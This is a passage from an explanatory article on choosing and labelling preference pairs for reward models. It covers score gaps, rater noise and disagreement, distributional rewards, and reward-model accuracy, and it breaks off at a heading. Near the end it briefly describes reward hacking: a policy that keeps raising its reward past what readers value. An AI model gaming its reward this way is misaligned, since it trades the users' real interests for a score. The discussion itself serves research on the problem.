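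So neither complete agreement nor an even split is best in general. The 85% isn't a target either, because a real reward model has billions of weights, and a pair can be informative about some of them and not others. It's also unclear which case real data resemble more. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model that represents texts as points in space to measure how different the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair were. Responses with a larger difference in quality scores tended to be closer together, the opposite of what the second case assumes. The researchers suspect that this result comes from the text model rather than the data.

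### Three meanings of "easy"

Researchers who sort pairs by difficulty measure at least three different things:

| Easy for whom | How researchers measure it | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Agreement between several people | The label is probably not a random mistake |
| An outside scorer | The gap under a finished reward model, or between an AI rater's scores | The scorer sees a clear winner |
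| The model in training | Its own reward gap, or its loss on the pair | A correct label will change the model little |

The gap given by an outside scorer is often called the explicit gap. In DPO, the gap given by the policy's own probabilities is called the implicit gap.

How strongly a label changes the reward model depends only on the gap between the model's scores for the two summaries. If all 22 voters reject a summary because one sentence makes no sense, but the model prefers it, the pair is obvious to people and still very useful for training, because the label is reliable and has a strong effect. Rater agreement alone doesn't show whether the model already ranks a pair correctly.

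*Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit gaps, and some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative explicit one. But the implicit gaps of a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model were strongly correlated, so the same pairs tend to be difficult for similar models.

In an extreme example from Huang, Wu and colleagues' *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model in training favored the correct one by 5.5. Sorting pairs by the reward model's score gap would mark this pair as easy, although its label is wrong.

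### Evidence for small gaps

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They gave Llama-3-8B a first round of DPO, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, giving 28 possible pairs per instruction. For each instruction, they chose the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. Another reward model labeled the pairs and acted as the judge.

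Pairs with the smallest gaps produced the best policies, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gaps. The order was the same when the researchers ranked pairs across the whole dataset. Over three rounds of training, the policy trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

Before the new training, the model's implicit rewards ranked only 61% to 63% of the large-gap pairs correctly, compared with 54% to 55% of the small-gap pairs. This conflicts with the usual explanation that the model had already learned the large-gap pairs. It was confidently wrong about many of them, so training on them should have produced large corrections. The researchers suggest that training on pairs the model was confident about led to overfitting.

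Qi and colleagues tested small gaps on four existing datasets in August 2025. They used a finished DPO model to calculate the implicit gap for every pair and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on those pairs, and separately trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table gives the reward model's RewardBench accuracy and the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

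| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | Policy: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps beat those trained on random pairs by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and the larger differences are unlikely to be chance. For policies, the advantage was 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each of these policy differences is smaller than its standard error, though all four favor the pairs with the smallest gaps. The policy's win rate was only 2.6% before DPO, so training on any of the pairs produced most of the improvement.

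The totals also don't show a weakness in reasoning. On three of the four datasets, the reward model trained on the smallest gaps scored lower on reasoning than the one trained on random pairs. On Skywork, its reasoning accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full dataset. Its gains over random pairs came mainly from difficult chat, where it scored 77.9% against 64.3%.

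Length may explain part of the overall advantage. The method tends to pick longer responses, and choosing the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from the random result to the small-gap result.

Both studies favour small gaps, but only the 2024 method saves money on raters, because it selects pairs before anyone labels them. The 2025 method can calculate the gap only once the winning response is known. It saves training time instead, cutting a run on Skywork from 126 minutes to 83, including the time spent selecting pairs.

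### Evidence against difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Gao, Alon and Metzler team that studied label noise) reached the opposite conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this three times, averaged the losses, and counted pairs with a high average loss as difficult.

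This measure was stable. The researchers trained four language models on ten data subsets each and recorded when each run learned to rank each of 300 test pairs. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, and a pair's average loss closely predicted its place in that order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

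This conflicts directly with the August 2025 result. The DPO loss is −ln σ(implicit gap), so pairs with a high loss have a small implicit gap, and one team discarded the kind of pair that the other kept. The teams used different selectors and starting models, and one trained on half of the data while the other trained on a tenth. But on UltraFeedback, the tenth with the smallest gaps produced a policy as good as the full dataset did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficult pairs do serious harm.

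The advantage of easy pairs may also be less certain than it looks. Pang and colleagues repeated the test with a newer AI judge while evaluating their own rival method. For Llama-3-8B, training on the easier half raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate was 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from longer responses, a tendency that Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge.

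In their own experiment, published in February 2026, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by explicit gap, the difference between the scores an AI rater had given the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group with ordinary DPO. Win rates were highest after training on the group with the largest gaps and lowest after training on the group with the smallest.

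They attribute this partly to a flaw in DPO. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred egg answer by 2 and that of the rejected one by 10. With β at 0.1, the scaled gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as in the first example, but the policy is now about seven times less likely to write the preferred answer. The risk is greatest when the two responses are very similar. A separate reward model can't fail this way, because it assigns scores instead of changing the probability of a response. The result is therefore weak evidence about which pairs are best for reward models.

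### Small gaps with a different loss

Pang and colleagues then used DPO for most pairs and an ordinary supervised loss for the 7,387 pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5. The supervised loss ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one:

loss = −average of ln(probability of each word or word-part in the preferred response)

| Training method, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena Hard |
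|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| DPO, then supervised loss for gaps under 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| DPO, then supervised loss for gaps under 1.0 | 6.5 | 25.5 | not reported |
| DPO, then supervised loss for gaps under 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | not reported |

The combined method did better on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena Hard, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers applied the supervised loss to more pairs. Part of the gain came from sorting the DPO pairs from easy to difficult.

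Developers paying for preferences should be cautious about this result. If the policy learns by imitating the preferred response, the comparison only determines which response it imitates. When two responses are almost equally good, imitating the other one might have worked just as well. The experiment therefore shows that these responses can be useful examples, but it doesn't show that the labels on close pairs are informative.

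### Reconciling the results

The clearest way to reconcile these studies is to use both kinds of gap. Huang and colleagues scored each pair like this:

score = size of explicit gap − size of implicit gap

A pair scores high when one response is the clear winner under an outside reward model but not under the policy. The researchers kept the top-scoring 40% of about 60,000 pairs and trained two policies on them with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one policy and 6.2 for the other, and the Arena Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

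Choosing pairs only for large explicit gaps, or only for small implicit gaps, also beat random selection. A pair with a clear winner that the model hasn't learned to recognise is therefore a good candidate for training, as the Bradley-Terry mathematics suggests. This removes the apparent conflict between the 2026 result for explicit gaps and the studies that favoured small implicit gaps, but not the conflict between the two 2025 studies that both used implicit gaps.

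| Study | Gap used | Labels | Best pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Cui and colleagues | Implicit | A reward model treated as the truth | Small gaps |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Implicit, measured by loss | Mainly AI ratings | Large gaps |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit and implicit | A reward model | Large explicit and small implicit gaps |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit | Human votes in one dataset, automatic labels in three | Small gaps |
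| Pang and colleagues | Explicit | AI ratings | Large gaps with DPO |

### How much wrong labels explain

Another possible explanation is that raters make more mistakes on close pairs. The study that most clearly favoured small gaps had no such mistakes, because the reward model that supplied the labels also defined the truth. When people supply the labels, a small gap might mean that the label is poor rather than useful.

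Suppose careful raters would split 70 to 30 on a close pair. With the feature difference fixed at 1, the information in one label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now suppose half of the raters are tired and guess, so the split becomes 60 to 40. The probability of each choice also responds only half as much to a change in the gap, and the information becomes:

(0.5 × 0.21)² / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.046

When raters sometimes guess on a close pair, it teaches the reward model about as much as a pair with a gap of 3 and careful raters. Guessing can therefore cancel the advantage of close pairs, and slightly more guessing would make the obvious pairs more useful. This agrees with the noise experiments, where removing close pairs improved policies only when the mistakes were concentrated on those pairs.

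Noise can also make sorting by implicit gap risky. Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by signed gap, so they first picked those where the selecting model strongly preferred the rejected response. Some of these pairs are useful corrections, but others are labelling mistakes. When the team kept only 5% of the human-labelled dataset instead of 10%, RewardBench accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.8%. The 5% still contained about 19,000 pairs, roughly three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that reached 73.3%, so a shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

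Ignoring the sign avoids this problem. In the example where the reward model preferred the wrong answer, keeping the sign would give a score of 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, among the highest in the dataset. Using only the sizes gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair is likely to be left out. But this method also leaves out pairs where the label is right and the model is confidently wrong.

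Gao, Li and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main problem. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still declined as training reached those pairs. But that test rules out only the possibility that most of the labels were wrong, because if half were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong.

A better test changed only the labels that disagreed with a strong reward model's scores. This raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B, much smaller gains than those from dropping the difficult half of the pairs. Unless the reward model failed to detect most of the wrong labels, something besides labeling errors must also have made the difficult pairs harmful.

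The researchers think this happens because some pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. They trained three sizes of the same model on pairs sorted from easy to difficult. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did best after 64% of the data, and the largest, with 14 billion, after 81%. Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously produce this difference. But the researchers estimated these percentages by fitting curves to scattered results, and all three models are far smaller than current leading ones.

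Noise therefore accounts for part of the conflict, probably a large part where close pairs get careless labels. The flaw in DPO and the limits of small models may account for some of the rest. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train reward models and policies on the same pairs, once with ordinary labels and once with carefully checked ones.

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for judging how AI systems use software tools, with five language models attempting each task. They dropped tasks that every model got completely right, because there was nothing to compare, and tasks that none got completely right, because the task or its answer key probably contained an error. They also balanced pairs with large differences in quality against pairs with small ones.

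### What this means for a feedback format

A format can raise agreement by steering raters towards obvious pairs. For instance, it might include a "too close to call" button, and the developer might replace every pair that raters skip. Consider 1,000 pairs, half with a gap of 1 and half with a gap of 5. Two raters would agree on about 80% of them. If raters skip half of the close pairs and the replacements all have a gap of 5, agreement rises to 89%. If the feature difference is the same for every pair, the total information falls by 47%. If the gap grows with the feature difference, it falls by only 4%.

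A format that helps raters judge close pairs has the opposite effect. It might highlight the differences between two responses, provide sources for checking a claim, or show the result of running code. If this stops the guessing in the earlier example, the split moves from 60–40 to 70–30. Agreement between two raters rises only from 52% to 58%, but each label carries 4.6 times as much information.

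| Format | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in information, feature difference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets raters skip close pairs | 80% | 89% | Falls by 47% |
| Helps raters judge close pairs | 52% | 58% | Rises 4.6-fold |

Showing two responses side by side can help by making a pair easy for raters to judge but no easier for the reward model. With the incomplete German translation described earlier, for example, the reward model may not yet have learned to penalise omissions.

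A developer can find out which kind of gain a new format produces by scoring the pairs with an existing reward model and grouping them by the gap between the two responses' scores. Within each group, the developer compares the two formats by rater agreement, the number of pairs raters skipped, and accuracy on a sample with expert labels. More accurate labels are worth paying for on pairs with small gaps, where the reward model is uncertain. If agreement rises only because more pairs fall in the groups with large gaps, the developer is mostly paying for labels the reward model could have predicted.

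## Deciding what to do with disagreement

Raters disagree about some pairs however carefully they judge them, because they want different things or because the prompt doesn't make clear what a good answer would be. A format that makes raters agree on these pairs can remove information the developer needs.

Suppose students ask an AI assistant how to pay for college. Response B explains the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and response A leaves it out. For the 60% of students who don't qualify, A is slightly better because it is shorter, so they gain 1 from seeing A instead of B. The other 40% lose 3. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a case like this, though the numbers here are invented. A vote picks A, but the average student is worse off with it:

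0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

Two of these students agree on the winner 52% of the time. If the developer instead tells raters to pick the response that most students would prefer, and 95% of them pick A, agreement rises to about 90% and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap rises from 0.41 to 2.9. The average loss is still 0.6, but the labels now contain almost no evidence of it.

A format that records the strength of a preference can preserve this information. On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3, a majority of three raters would call A slightly better (1) and a minority of two would call B much better (−3), which also averages −0.6. But NVIDIA's filter would drop both −3s.

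Scores can also preserve how much the answer matters to each rater. If everyone gives B a 4, while 60% of raters give A a 5 and the other 40% give it a 1, then A averages 3.4 and loses. Standardising each rater's scores could undo this. If the raters had scored only these two responses, all their scores would become +1 or −1, and A would win, as it would in a majority vote. Standardising removes differences in how people use the scale, but also differences in how much the answer matters to them.

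### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* looks at contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 annotations that NVIDIA had filtered out. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair:

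| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a server in prose, and in the other it displayed a database command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

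The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, which may be too strong. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or layout, even when everyone agrees on the winner, so such a difference in a contested pair doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement. Annotators could also have guessed on some of these pairs. But errors in the responses appeared in at most about a quarter of the sample, so checking facts would settle only a minority of the disputes.

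### What one reward learns from mixed raters

Siththaranjan's team uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input. In the Pell Grant example, the hidden context is the student's income. It can also be the instructions a rater received or a momentary lapse of attention.

The researchers prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen responses:

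Borda count = average share of raters who prefer the response to each alternative

With two responses, this gives the same winner as a simple vote. A third response can change the winner. Suppose response C also explains the grant but contains a confusing sentence, so every student finds it 0.5 worse than B:

| Response | Average benefit, compared with B | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
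|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C | −0.5 | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60% of students still prefer A to B. The reward model also ranks A well above C, although C is better for the average student. The rewards therefore depend partly on which other responses the developer happened to include.

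Raters can exploit this rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data. If the low-income students lost only 0.1 from seeing A, the vote between A and B would be the same, but A would be better on average. Regression on scores does recover the average if raters report their benefits on a common scale.

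This problem doesn't arise when raters differ only through random error that follows the same distribution for every response. In that case, a Bradley-Terry model normally ranks responses by their average benefit. But the average isn't always the right goal. The researchers warn that it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

### Dropping the pair, taking the vote or keeping the vote share

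If the developer drops the Pell Grant pair, it won't push the reward model towards A. But the model will still have to score answers about the grant, and it will rely on what it learned elsewhere, perhaps that shorter answers are better. The agreement-filtering experiments described earlier measured average performance, so they can't show how dropping contested pairs affects a minority.

Taking the majority label sets the target for A at 1. Training then keeps widening the gap, as if every student preferred A.

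Keeping the vote share sets the target at 0.6, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41. Training on every rater's label separately has the same effect, because three labels for A and two for B have the same average loss as one label with a target of 0.6. *Diverging Preferences* therefore tested vote shares, in effect, when it compared Bradley-Terry models trained on every label with models trained on one combined label per pair.

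Training on vote shares did not improve accuracy, which was 64.8% with every label and 66.3% with combined labels on MultiPref, and 67.8% and 68.3% on HelpSteer2. With 500 test pairs from each dataset, these differences could be due to chance. Each pair had only a few votes, which may also explain why training on every label didn't shrink the gaps on contested pairs. A model had to learn from similar pairs which ones people would dispute. It may instead have learned to reward qualities such as length, which most raters like but some don't.

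A target vote share of 0.5 can mean that all raters find the two responses equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Even predicting the share perfectly doesn't distinguish these cases, and the developer might safely ignore only the first.

### Modelling each rater's reliability

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can estimate how reliable each person is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one true preference, which each rater reports correctly with a fixed probability. Their method is equivalent to the flip-rate loss described earlier, with a separate error rate for each rater. It repeatedly estimates whether each label is correct, then uses those estimates to update the policy and the raters' reliabilities:

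chance that a label is correct = p × R / [p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − R)]

Here p is the policy's current estimate of the probability that the rater's choice is truly better, and R is the rater's reliability. Suppose a low-income student with a reliability of 0.9 picks response B. When p is 0.4, her label has an 86% chance of being correct. If the majority's labels bring p down to 0.05, that chance falls to 32%. Her label then pushes the policy towards B with a strength of 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, compared with 0.95 under ordinary DPO.

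The method sets each rater's reliability to the average of these chances across their labels. A student who differs from the majority only about grants would therefore keep a high reliability, but one whose tastes differ on many topics would lose influence on all of them, much as someone who clicks at random would.

Cao's team tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data comes from 227 identified annotators. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each difference has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. Neither gain is conclusive on its own, but the team reports that both held up with a different AI judge.

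The gain may not depend on knowing who gave each label. On UltraFeedback prompts, where the data didn't identify raters, the researchers used one reliability for the whole dataset, and the method still raised the win rate by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Mistral's win rate depended on the starting estimate of reliability. It was 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9 and about 31% with the other three values, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO.

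Cao and colleagues treat dissent mainly as unreliability, and AlpacaEval can't measure any harm this does to the dissenters. An AI judge gives one verdict on each comparison, so a policy can improve its win rate by serving the majority better and everyone else worse. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs that people agreed on (73%). The researchers also examined 50 divisive prompts from WildBench, another chatbot test. When people might disagree about whether to refuse a request, WildBench's AI judge always favoured the response that complied. Responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost five times out of six.

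### Predicting a distribution

A reward model can also predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version in *Diverging Preferences* predicts an average reward and a standard deviation for each response. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie, and one of more than 1.5 as a strong preference.

Suppose the average difference between two responses is 0.2 in favour of A. If the spread of that difference is 2, the model predicts that 26% of raters will strongly prefer A and 20% will strongly prefer B. If the spread is 0.3, it predicts that 83% will call the pair a tie. These predictions distinguish a split from a tie, which a vote share can't do.

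The researchers measured how well each reward model detected strongly contested pairs. The detection figure in the table is the chance that a contested pair looks more contested to the model than an agreed pair does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models with a single reward, a smaller gap counted as a sign of disagreement:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
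|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Single reward, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

If the MultiPref test set was typical, it had about 55 strongly contested pairs, and each detection figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The improvement from 0.46 to 0.62 is therefore probably real. But a model with a detection figure of 0.62 puts a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order almost 40% of the time, so a developer couldn't rely on it to decide which pairs need more raters.

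The preference strengths seem to matter. An earlier loss from Siththaranjan's team, which uses only the winner of each pair, reached just 53.3% accuracy and a detection figure of 0.55 on MultiPref.

A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan's team did this by scoring each response at the first percentile of its predicted rewards. If response A has an average reward of 0.5 and a spread of 2, its score is 0.5 − 2.33 × 2 = −4.2. If response B has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.1, its score is −0.2, so B scores higher.

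The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two sets without telling the reward model which was which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
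| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using the first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities of fixed rewards, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities of fixed rewards, using the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reduction in harmful choices came from using the low end of the predicted distribution, not from predicting a distribution alone. This rule is sensible when raters disagree about safety, but it would favour something bland over a poem that half of readers love and half dislike.

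This experiment and the tests in *Diverging Preferences* evaluated reward models but didn't train policies with them. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies on rewards with an average and a spread, and they report better results than standard RLHF on most benchmarks. But their spread measures the reward model's uncertainty, and more data could reduce that uncertainty without reducing real differences between users. So of the methods that model disagreement, only *RE-PO* has results for policies trained on conflicting human labels.

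### Reasons not to preserve every disagreement

Training on both sides of a disagreement can also mislead a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Specifying in advance what raters should look for helped avoid this. Opposite labels may cancel out on substance, leaving the model to learn whatever minor patterns remain. The researchers give no figures for this effect and call it under-studied.

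They do give figures for clearer criteria. They had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and used the labels to improve an existing reward model:

| Help for annotators | Average benchmark result |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Criteria for each pair, drafted by AI | 72.1 |
| Criteria, detailed rules, search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

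The criteria alone added 0.7 points, hardly more than the 0.6-point variation the researchers had already found between the three sets. The rules and tools added another 2.1 points, but search engines and code checks help most when a question has a right answer. About three-quarters of the pairs in the wider collection involved such questions, and annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't determine a winner. The results therefore support clearer criteria for factual questions more than for matters of taste. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

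The Skywork team also trained policies with its new reward models, and they did better on four chatbot tests than policies trained with its older ones. That improvement reflects the whole project, including 26 million selected pairs, so we can't tell from it how much clearer criteria or the treatment of conflicting labels contributed.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that some ratings express no real preference, and cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, they found 683 cases in which a participant rated nearly identical material twice. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100.

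The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the text was identical but the ratings conflicted. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and that in 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

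These 44 cases show why a split vote isn't enough to establish that people have different values. If raters are answering at random, a vote share or a predicted distribution will reproduce the noise in their answers. But all 44 cases already had conflicting ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the standard that the ratings set. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, so keeping only their ratings would make the standard stricter. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri's team leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model, and they did not train policies.

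### Telling the cases apart

Showing raters some pairs twice, as suggested earlier for measuring random error, also reveals whether a split is stable. The second showing should preferably be days later, so that raters don't remember their answers. Suppose 60% of raters pick A. All raters might prefer A but make mistakes 40% of the time, or 60% might reliably prefer A and 40% reliably prefer B. Two different raters would agree 52% of the time in both cases, but only in the second would each rater consistently give the same answer twice.

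If every rater has a stable preference and reports it wrongly with probability e, the earlier agreement formula, (1 − e)² + e², gives the share of raters who repeat their answer. The developer can use it to find e, and then:

share who really prefer A = (0.60 − e) / (1 − 2e)

| Raters who repeat their answer | Error rate | Share who really prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40% | 100% |
| 55% | 34% | 82% |
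| 70% | 18% | 66% |
| 85% | 8% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

When only 55% of answers repeat, most of the apparent disagreement is random error. A developer would need to pool many similar pairs to estimate these rates, because a few votes on one pair provide very little information.

Repeated answers can't show whether raters understood the question in the same way. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. So the developer should also ask for a short reason, or offer a list of reasons based on the causes in *Diverging Preferences*. If a dissenter points to a factual error, the developer can check it and may find that the minority is right. Raters sometimes invent reasons after answering, so a reason is more convincing when the rater gives it both times.

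Finally, the developer should check whether different groups of raters vote differently. Suppose 100 students judge the Pell Grant pair and 60 of them pick A. Of the 100, 60 don't qualify for the grant and 40 do. If income makes no difference, A should get about 36 votes from those who don't qualify and 24 from those who do. If it gets 57 and 3 instead, income explains almost all of the disagreement. The developer should choose the groups before looking at the votes, or confirm the pattern on new pairs, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that fits by chance.

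| What the checks find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters don't repeat their answers | Guessing or no settled preference | Clarify the question, collect more ratings or drop the pair |
| Dissenters identify a real error | Other raters missed it | Correct the label |
| Raters read the prompt differently | Missing detail in the prompt | Add the detail, or reward asking for it |
| Stable answers that follow groups | Different needs | Give the reward model the relevant context |
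| Stable answers that follow no known group | Personal taste | Keep the strengths and the split |

In the Pell Grant example, the developer could add the student's financial situation to the prompt and ask raters to judge the response for that student. If the raters then vote as the students in each group did, two raters will agree about 90% of the time for students who don't qualify and 86% for those who do. These rates are close to what the developer got by asking what most students would prefer, but the reward model can now learn that low-income students need response B.

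## Whether a better reward model gives a better policy

Most studies of feedback formats report the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs but don't evaluate a policy trained with it. That accuracy predicts fairly well how good a reward model will be at picking the best of several finished responses. It is worse at predicting how good a policy will be after reinforcement learning, where a less accurate reward model sometimes produces a better policy.

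### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Suppose one reward model scores answer A 0.4 and answer B 1.2, while another scores them 0.79 and 0.80. Both rank B first, so they are equally accurate on this pair. But a policy trained with the second model gains almost no reward by writing B instead of A.

Accuracy also depends on which responses the developer tests. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 for each detail about boiling eggs, and its training and test pairs contain answers with up to four details. Readers value the first four details just as the reward model does, but each further detail makes the answer 0.2 worse for them:

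| Details in the answer | Reward | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The reward model ranks every test pair correctly, but a policy that keeps raising its reward will eventually include ten details, even though readers prefer four. Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

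A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on newer preference data. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model for Meta's AI characters on preference data up to September 2024. In logged conversations, it ranked 72.5% of the September pairs correctly but only 56% to 58% of the pairs in three later batches. In live chats between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Reward models that were also trained on the newer pairs ranked those pairs much more accurately. The prompts may also have changed between batches, so the new policies may not be the only cause of the drop.

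### The case for moderate accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They used a dataset of about 5,300 ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. For relevance, factuality and completeness, they trained reward models for different numbers of steps, which gave them a range of accuracies. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. Another reward model graded the policies on each quality:

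| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

The main weakness of this experiment is its graders, which were barely more accurate than the best reward models. The relevance grader was wrong in about 30% of its own test cases, so it could easily have ranked two similar policies in the wrong order. The paper shows the policy results only as plots and doesn't report how much they vary between runs. If most of the reward models were moderately accurate, the one that gave the best policy would often be moderately accurate by chance alone. The result is a reason to doubt that accuracy is enough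 to give a good policy, but it doesn't justify aiming for moderate accuracy.

### Rewards that are accurate but flat

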